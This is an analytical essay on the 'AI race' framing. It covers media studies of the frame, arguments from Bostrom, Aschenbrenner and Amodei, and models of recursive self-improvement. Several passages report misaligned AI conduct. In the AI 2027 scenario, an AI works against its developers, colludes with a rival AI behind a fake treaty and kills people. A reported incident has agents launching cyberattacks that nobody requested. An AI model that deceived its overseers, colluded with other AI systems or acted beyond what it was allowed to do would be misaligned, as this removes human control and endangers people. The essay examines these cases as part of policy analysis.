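These examples show how the quotation changed, but not how typical they are. In *Mainframes* (2020), CSET researchers tried to measure the race frame by searching more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for an "AI competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. It covered arms races and "Sputnik moments", but also battles for talent and rivalry between companies.

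The researchers also coded whether each use of the frame was meant to *motivate* a change, *explain* the state of the world, or *critique* the frame itself. Explanation was by far the most common purpose, though motivation and critique became more common over time. In the United States, people from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to motivate change. Abroad, the French and Russian governments did so most often.

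The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew after 2012, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. The share then fell because the total number of articles about AI grew faster.

In a larger study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used a program to look for competition terms, such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "superiority", within 20 characters of a mention of AI. This competition frame appeared in 1,702 articles, more than any of the study's three other frames: killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work.

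In 2020 there were 728 articles that used the race frame, about 43% of the nine-year total. They made up only 1.3% of the AI articles published that year, which implies that 2020 also accounted for about 45% of all the AI articles in the sample. The high count therefore reflects the volume of AI coverage that year. The share of AI articles using the race frame had peaked in 2015, fallen, and then levelled off. Putin spoke in 2017, so he can't have started the race frame, and these yearly figures give no sign that he made it much more common.

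Several features of the method make 1.3% a rough number:

- *It misses articles.* The researchers read 250 articles in which the program had found no frame, and judged that six of them did contain one. If that rate held throughout, the program missed about 2,900 articles across the four frames, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. An estimate based on six articles is very uncertain, but the true share could easily be double.
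- *Much of the sample is not journalism.* PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 articles. With PRWeb and Business Wire, the press-release services account for about 30%.
- *Important outlets are absent.* The database did not include The Verge, where Horowitz found the quotation, or The Washington Post, which later published Altman.

Imbrie and colleagues concluded that outlets for general readers had "converged" on the competition frame. This seems too strong, because the program found that frame in about one AI article in 75, although it was the most common of the four. More than 95% of the articles used none of the frames, and many were plain financial reporting.

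Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. One of the four dominant metaphors combined a journey with a race. People from industry used it very consistently, while campaigners and academics switched between many frames. This agrees with CSET's finding that technology companies are prominent among those who use the race to argue for change.

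None of these studies measures the winner-take-all claim, and nobody else appears to have counted it in news coverage. Imbrie and colleagues would count a story about two companies in a "battle" for AI engineers, even if it never suggested that the winner would dominate everyone else. Putin's sentence contains none of the search terms they list, so an article that quoted it but used no other race language might not count. Musk's reply, with its "competition for AI superiority", would count twice. To measure the claim, researchers would have to record whether each article says that the leader's advantage will last, and whether it says that the leader will dominate everyone else.

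### Five texts and the five premises

The table applies the same kind of reading by hand to five of the texts, comparing each with the five premises of the winner-take-all argument. The entries are judgements about what each author argues, excluding any quotations from Putin. The Commission's row is based on its executive summary and the introduction to its draft, and Altman's on his opening paragraphs and his proposals.

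| | There is a finish line | A small lead grows | Rivals can't catch up | The gap becomes power over states | The winner keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2017 | silent | silent | denies | implies | implies |
| Horowitz, 2018 | denies | denies | depends on the scenario | depends on how armies use AI | states, as an assumption |
| NSCAI, 2021 | denies | silent | denies | implies | only with testing and safeguards |
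| Altman, 2024 | implies | silent | denies, for now | implies | implies |
| Afifi-Sabet, 2026 | implies | silent | silent | implies | unsure |

Allen, the Commission and Altman all warned that the United States could lose its lead, or was already losing it. Allen wrote that the American lead had shrunk over ten years, and Altman that continued leadership was "far from guaranteed". These warnings only make sense if rivals can catch up, but the winner-take-all claim requires that they can't. Altman could answer that rivals can catch up only until someone crosses the finish line. That is consistent, but the whole argument then depends on what happens at the finish line, which he does not describe in the passages his row is based on.

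The premise about power has wider support, since every author backs it at least in part. They mostly mean ordinary kinds of power, such as better weapons, cyberattacks and a stronger economy. Allen compared AI with nuclear weapons but did not explain how a country with better AI would deal with a nuclear-armed opponent.

The column about a small lead growing into a large one has the fewest entries. Only Horowitz addresses it, when he considers AGI as a possible end point, and he thinks it unlikely. Most of the people who argued for it were writing about machines that could improve themselves and did not quote Putin. Some had made the argument decades before he spoke.

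## From leading in AI to a decisive advantage through superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether the first project to build a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts and how far behind the second project is. Based on past technologies, he expected the gap between serious competitors to be a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and probably none will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

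Bostrom wrote about *projects*, which could belong to companies or governments, and he thought the holder of the advantage might be the AI itself. The idea is a step in his argument that building a superintelligence could end in catastrophe, because no one could stop a machine with a decisive strategic advantage from pursuing badly chosen goals.

Between 2024 and 2026, several writers turned Bostrom's conditional claim into advice for the United States. Bostrom treated the gap between first and second place as something to estimate, but most of these writers treat it as something a government can lengthen by keeping chips from China or guarding the leading companies' secrets. Their argument is hard to refute by pointing out that China is close behind, because they can reply that this is why the government must act, but it also depends on the policy working.

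### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the most complete version. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms had each been growing about threefold a year, or tenfold together. If that continued, AGI was plausible by 2027.
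2. Companies could then run a vast number of copies of the AGI as AI researchers. These might make ten years' worth of algorithmic progress in about one year, which would produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would speed up the rest of science and technology in the same way, including weapons.
4. A lead of a year or two, or perhaps three, would therefore be decisive in a war.

Aschenbrenner illustrated the last step with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had weapons a few decades ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed most of the Iraqi army's equipment and lost a few hundred soldiers. If superintelligence squeezed decades of military research into a few years, a short lead would become a gap in weapons as large as the one in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but he thought the advantage would probably be decisive even against a country that had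 them.

Aschenbrenner openly argues for three of the five premises, namely that there is a finish line, that a small lead grows, and that the gap becomes power over other states. He rejects the premise that rivals can't catch up, at least as a description of 2024. He thought China could build enough computing power to compete and could steal the rest of what it needed. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed his forecast that, without much better security, the United States would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He wanted the government to help secure the laboratories and expected it to end up running an AGI project.

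Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to controlling much smarter AI, which he calls an "unsolved technical problem" but a solvable one, and he warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. His conclusion depends on that optimism. His remedy is a bigger lead, since a country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can spend some of that time on safety. On his own account, then, the winner of a close race is less likely to control what it has built. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, notes that his case for a government takeover depends on AI staying controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened his optimism about this.

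### Amodei and the temporary lead

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than most Nobel Prize winners, and suggested that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The part that matters here is a short passage on war and democracy. Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, so he proposed that democracies make sure of it in three stages:

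- A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.
- The coalition uses AI to become militarily superior, and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it.
- More and more countries accept, until even the most hostile governments are better off giving up the competition.

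He thought the democracies might be able to make their lead last at the end of this process. This is a plan for winning, but the outcome would hardly be winner-take-all in the full sense, because the losing countries would still receive cures and economic growth even though they could no longer challenge the coalition.

Amodei also doubted the fast takeoff that would make such a plan easy. The essay rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments take time, data are scarce and people resist change. If he is right, the leader would need years to turn its lead into better weapons, and a rival could use those years to catch up. The blockade on chips would therefore have to hold for much longer than if takeoff happened within days. The essay also largely takes control of the AI for granted, and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of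 Technology*, later called it a dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed".

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and many commentators took R1 as proof that American controls on chip exports had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost in line with the normal fall in prices. Cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips, he argued, because companies would spend the savings on training smarter models.

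He then predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have those chips. The world would be "bipolar" if Chinese companies had them too. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, he wrote, there was "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage.

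Amodei says a small lead could grow, gives one reason and doesn't estimate how likely this is. He argues at length that rivals can't catch up if governments enforce the export controls. He doesn't address the question of control.

Amodei's bipolar world complicates the claim that AI decides everything. He thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", because it has a larger industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. For his unipolar world to go as he hoped, the American lead in AI would have to be large enough to outweigh these advantages, and he didn't discuss how large that is. In a footnote he added that the aim is to keep China and other authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

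404 Media objected that an American and a Chinese version of the AI future "aren't really the only choices available to us". This limited point seems right, because Amodei's two worlds differ only in who has the chips. They leave out the possibility that both countries agree to limits, or that neither controls its AI.

### AI 2027 and Superintelligence Strategy

Two texts from the spring of 2025 take the decisive advantage seriously and arrive at much gloomier conclusions about trying to get one.

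*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed story set in the near future about two invented AI companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses its models to do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By the autumn, DeepCent is about two months behind, and OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them. A committee of company executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

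The story has two endings. In one, the committee decides that a two-month lead is too short to risk losing. OpenBrain continues development, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal behind a fake peace treaty, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows development, pools the country's computing power and builds a system it can trust. The United States becomes the dominant power, a handful of people hold enormous power, and the Chinese government falls after its own AI betrays it.

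AI 2027 supports the premise about growth with explicit forecasts of how much AI will speed up research, and officials in its story worry that a lead of months could undo nuclear deterrence. Rivals in the story can steal from the leader and follow closely behind. AI 2027 does not assume that the winner controls what it has built. Its two endings start from the same lead, and whether that lead results in dominance or extinction depends on whether the AI does what its owners want. In the first ending, the committee gambles on the AI because it fears losing. A story like this is weak evidence, since its writers chose what happens in it. But it does show that someone can accept most of the winner-take-all argument and still conclude that racing leads to defeat.

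*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They grant that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm the others, but they argue that rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, a rival would be at the winner's mercy, and if it failed, an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone. Either way, the rival would have a reason to attack first, starting with spies and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres.

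The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It reverses the usual argument, because the more convincing the claim that the winner takes all, the more reason everyone else has to stop the winner. They accept that superintelligence would bring decisive power, but reject the premise that rivals must let it happen. They assume that a rival can see the project coming and damage it badly enough without starting a major war. They still want the United States to compete by making more chips at home and to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. Schmidt had moved some way from the call to "organize to win" in the 2021 NSCAI report.

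### Into government and the press

The idea that leading in AI could bring a major advantage was in Washington before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The first sweeping controls on chip exports to China date from October 2022. Much of the discussion in this period was vague about the advantages, which helps to explain why *Situational Awareness*, which specified them, found readers. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quoted Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage", and mentioned that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

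In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence by Bostrom's standards. The Commission also proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Defense Department to give the AI industry's orders the highest priority.

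The recommendation sets a goal to reach first but includes little else of the argument that reaching it would be decisive. The comparison with the Manhattan Project implies the rest, since readers know that the project produced a weapon that ended a war. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did. The precedent supports the claim that a government can develop a technology first by spending heavily, but counts against the claim that being first is decisive. Four months after the recommendation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticised the proposal, arguing that China would notice such a project and respond.

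In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios published an interview with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether the United States or China prevailed in what the article called an arms race. He was troubled that private companies, rather than the government, were developing the technology. VandeHei and Allen added that the effort to stay ahead made the Manhattan Project look tiny.

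In the Axios article, the conditional has become a planning assumption. The article assumes that the race will have a winner and that the winner will keep its lead, and it discusses how government and companies should work together on that basis. Sullivan himself mentioned catastrophe alongside defeat, so he did not assume that an American victory would be safe. He may also have had reasons he couldn't give reporters, but Axios readers had to take both assumptions on trust.

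### Three meanings of winning

By 2025 American officials and executives were using "win" for at least three different things.

| What the winner has | How anyone would know | Can a loser recover? | What selling advanced chips to China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence before anyone else | One developer reaches it | Only if the lead doesn't last | Helps China get there |
| Military superiority | The balance of forces, or a war | Yes, by rearming | Strengthens China's forces |
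| A world that runs on its technology | Market share | Yes, by selling better or cheaper products | Can help the United States win |

Aschenbrenner and the Commission use winning the race to mean achieving superintelligence. Amodei's goal in 2024 and 2025 was military superiority through powerful AI. David Sacks, an investor whom Trump put in charge of AI policy at the White House, did the most to establish the commercial meaning, which defines victory by market share. By his definition, the United States would win if most of the world used American chips and models in five years, and lose if it used chips from the Chinese company Huawei and models from DeepSeek.

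Sacks chose this definition partly because he rejected the argument behind the first one. In August 2025 he wrote that those who had forecast a rapid takeoff, with one model improving itself and leaving the others behind, had been wrong. The leading models were bunched together and kept overtaking one another. So the official most associated with winning the AI race had publicly denied that a small lead grows into a large one. (He wrote this before AI began to speed up AI research as much as it has in 2026, so it is weaker evidence now than it was then.)

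*Winning the Race*, the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, describes in its introduction a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The next sentence explains that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan proposes to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. This is market dominance with some military benefits, not Bostrom's world domination, although the quoted phrase sounds like it out of context. Microsoft had similar dominance over office computers in the 1990s, which did not stop other countries from governing themselves.

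Market dominance can still bring political power through the kind of dependence Putin warned about when he talked of someone abroad pressing a button. It also gives the leader a reason to spread its technology, whereas someone hoping for a decisive strategic advantage wants to keep it to themselves.

The difference is clearest in the dispute over chip sales. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei called for a ban on exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Trump administration blocked those exports in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, and Sacks defended the sales as a way to keep Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Both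 sides wanted the United States to win, but they disagreed about selling China the chips because they meant different things by winning, and evidence about chips alone could not settle that.

Some writers use more than one meaning of "leading in AI" at once. Anthropic's 2026 paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028 says that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI, and one reason it gives is that the leaders can shape the rules and norms for it. That reason fits leading in the sense of market share. The same paper also refers to "tools for AI dominance" and to a lead in computing power that the United States should avoid squandering, which fit the race to build the strongest model. A reader who accepts the modest argument about rules may also come to believe the larger one about dominance.

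### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei, who had done much to popularise the idea of a unipolar world, changed his position in 2026. In June he was still describing cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies, which The Decoder called "Cold War logic in AI clothing". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the industry to slow down.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

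His 2025 essay said that AI that builds better AI might turn a temporary American lead into a durable one. In September 2026, the same process became his first reason for slowing down. The two positions are consistent, since the process that lets a leader pull away may also put the leader's system beyond its control. But together they make the 2025 strategy much less attractive, because the leader must either use the process and risk losing control, or hold back and give up its best chance of making the lead permanent.

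*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes slowing AI development. One of its five principles for American legislation is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. One way to set this limit is to require a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help develop the next. Another principle would moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

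He kept the old view of rivals, writing that pausing AI altogether was infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Chinese companies have been building AI for years, so "first" must refer to some more powerful kind of AI. The sentence still implies that the race has a finish line, but it doesn't specify which kind of AI would mark it.

Amodei was much more relaxed about his own company's lead. He wrote that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic had at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. So he accepts that a company may give up some of its lead for a good reason, but he wants a country to protect its lead while slowing down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats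 eye oversight*, quotes his plan for doing both. The United States would regulate at home while blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protecting its models from theft and cracking down on distillation.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, had already objected to the September proposal and sided with Trump's "whoever wins" posts. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how long the United States can delay without losing its lead. Amodei thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But in January 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek was only 7 to 10 months behind. If the lead is still about that size and China doesn't slow down as well, a one-year delay would erase it.

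The measures proposed or adopted are much smaller than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated their effects using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout the takeoff. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January, but the estimated delay from this is only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day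 figure is somewhat too low.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on how many months ahead it is. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more work, that computing power can do the jobs of researchers, workers and, if necessary, soldiers. Even if China's best model were just as good, the United States could then have about nine times as many copies at work. This is a better argument for slowing down than a lead measured in months, but Parrack discusses its weak points, including that export controls might fail or that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't.

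Neither argument explains how the lead becomes power over China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei, in his September essay, asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, we should assume that the United States will still control it. That question is especially awkward for Amodei, because his case for slowing down rests on evidence that companies don't fully control the systems they have now.

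Lifland would go further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. But if China seems determined to race whatever happens, Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

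## Does a small lead grow into a large one?

People who debate how long the United States can wait usually measure its lead in months, but how much a month matters depends on how AI improves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep up. The claim that a small lead grows into a large one therefore assumes a particular pattern of AI progress, and a simple equation shows how much that pattern matters.

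### The growth law

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = effort ÷ resistance to improvement

Effort is the skilled work that goes into making the system smarter, whether people do it or the system does. Resistance is how hard it is to find a further improvement. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once the system did most of the work on itself, because each improvement would make it better at improving itself. Resistance could rise because researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first, or fall because finding one missing idea might make many others easy.

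Suppose that effort and resistance each change as some power of the system's capability, C. Bostrom's fraction then becomes

dC/dt = kC^p

where dC/dt is the speed at which capability grows, k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If an AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research, and research gets no harder, p is 1. If research also becomes half as hard each time capability doubles, p is 2. If it becomes twice as hard instead, p is 0 and capability grows in a straight line.

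With p = 1 and capability doubling every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as a follower moving along the same curve half a year behind. With p = 0, the ratio shrinks. If both start from zero, the leader is twice as capable one year after it starts but only about 11% more capable after five.

With p = 2, the ratio grows without limit. The solution of the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, called the blow-up point, and with k = 1 a system's capability equals one divided by the number of years until that date.

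| Time until the leader's blow-up point | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.01 year (under four days) | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

Although the follower is six months behind in every row, the capability gap varies with p and, when p is 2, with how close the leader is to the blow-up point.

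The example assumes that both sides are on the same curve, which they may not be. If the leader doubles its capability every six months and the follower every twelve, the ratio between them doubles every year even though p is 1 for both. A lead of this kind grows because the leader has more chips or better researchers, and it stops growing if the follower gets them too. The ratios also depend on what C measures. A model that needs a tenth of the computing power to reach a given score is ten times as efficient, but not necessarily ten times as good at designing weapons.

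No real process follows the p = 2 curve to its end, because it ends at infinite capability. Well before that, the leader would have to build each new system faster than anyone can train one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds the time each system takes to develop to a model of AI research. Its "reproduction number", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics, compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later productivity with how much harder the remaining research becomes. When the number is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones. But if the number is 2 and each development cycle takes half a year, an extra gain can at most double every half-year, however much money and staff a company adds.

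Research can also get stuck on whatever AI is bad at. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the two parts cost the same today, making one of them free would only double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which p is above 1 for a while and then falls back.

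These limits may come too late to help the follower. In the table, the leader is already six times as capable with five weeks to go, so the outcome depends on how capable it becomes before something stops its growth.

### Could one project pull away?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both thought that machine intelligence could speed up growth enormously, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

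Yudkowsky thought one project could gain a large lead over its rivals. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, yet humans have reached the moon. He took this as a sign that intelligence does not become sharply harder to improve around the human level. He also thought that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would have a new kind of feedback loop, since better brains had not improved the process of evolution and better scientific tools had not given scientists better brains. A project with a few deep insights might therefore go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or less, and its rivals could not easily borrow its improvements, because they would not fit a differently designed AI.

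Hanson answered with the example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built tools to improve its own work, including the mouse, and hoped these would help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but it did not increase its lead over the rest of the industry, which adopted its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive" because the tools helped with only a small part of the work and the rest depended on the team's brains.

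Hanson also pointed to farming and industry. Each made the human economy grow many times faster, but the first adopters did not end up with everything, because others copied them and traded with them. He thought the next such change might cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to weeks or months. But he expected AI to improve through many small contributions from different places, so a project that cut itself off from the others would fall behind.

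Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson is about whether progress consists of a few big ideas or many small ones. Modern AI looks more like Yudkowsky's picture in one respect. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that its intelligence comes mostly from one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. But several companies learnt to do this and none has kept it to itself, which favours Hanson on whether a lead grows. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he expected one project to pull away when an AI took over the whole job of improving itself, which hasn't happened yet.

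Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). By "slow" he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which is still far faster than anything in history. His main reason was that before anyone builds a world-changing AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that changes the world slightly less. He was not persuaded by the argument that AI could leap ahead as humans did over chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting animals for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product, whereas AI companies are looking for useful abilities and are unlikely to miss an easy and enormous improvement for long.

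If Christiano is right, the leader will face rivals that already have AI almost as good as its own, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for the leader to pull away. The p = 2 curve in the table passes Christiano's test. If C stood for world output, the curve would finish a four-year doubling four years before the blow-up point and begin its first one-year doubling two years before it. The curve has no jumps, yet a follower six months behind still ends up with a fiftieth of the leader's capability. Smooth progress gives everyone more warning, but it protects the follower only if p stays low.

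### Is p above 1?

Forethought, a research organisation, has studied what would happen if AI took over improving AI software while the chip supply stayed fixed. Better software would mean better AI researchers, who would write better software, and the leader would not have to wait for new factories. In 2025 Forethought's Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that such a feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. If three years of progress took one year, a six-month lead would be worth about eighteen months at the old pace.

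Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how researchers commonly estimate whether the process would feed itself. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, mainly staff and computing power, and call the result r. If r is above 1, AI's growing research ability more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, which is the same condition as p above 1. In Davidson's illustrative chart, the curves with r above 1 shoot upwards five to eight months after AI takes over the research, while those with r below 1 fizzle out.

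Such estimates may be too high, because some algorithms work better with more computing power. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a company whose new algorithms seem to make training about three times as efficient. Part of that gain comes from the company's larger training run, and at the previous year's scale the gain is only 2.5-fold. Computing power would hardly grow during a software explosion, so the lower figure applies. Davidson guesses that the bias is small, since companies probably compare their models every few months, but asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

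While people still do part of the work, whether progress feeds itself depends on more than r. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the amount that a more capable AI adds to research effort and the amount that more efficient algorithms add to capability. Progress feeds itself if the product is greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to reach that threshold. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since companies launched coding agents.

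If the 9% estimate is right, p was still below 1 when Cunningham and colleagues published it in September 2026. AI was speeding up AI research, but if companies had stopped adding chips and staff, progress would have slowed and a six-month lead would have mattered less each year. They call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising, so it could pass 15% soon.

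They also warn that an acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at tuning algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that depends on scarce data or slow experiments. A company might then have a rapidly growing lead in AI research but a much smaller one in military capabilities.

Even a p above 1 might describe the whole industry and not any single company. Burtsev simulates several laboratories that can learn from one another. When the laboratories are closed, the leading one starts at the threshold of self-amplification, the others start below it, and the gap between them grows gradually. When they are open, none of them reaches the threshold alone, but improvements pass between them and the group takes off. The group gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose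 the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the years mean little. But the simulation shows that progress can run away without a runaway leader, and that anything that carries improvements to rivals, such as copying or distillation, can speed up progress while shortening the lead.

### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

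A rival following the same curve six months behind would trail OpenAI by 0.011 on the old line and by 0.078 on the new one. The gap is seven times as large for the same lead time, which fits the premise that a small lead grows. However, the new line bends only once, while progress on the p = 2 curve keeps getting faster. Six months after the bend, the rival reaches the steep part too, and the gap then stays at 0.078. It would grow further only if the line steepened again, which is hard to judge from METR's 13 models, few of which are from after the bend.

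The bend may also reflect OpenAI catching up on delayed work rather than AI improving itself. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI solved an old problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. The data fit this quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the years before the bend were unusually flat. A company catching up with its own plans can move very fast for a while, but there is no reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

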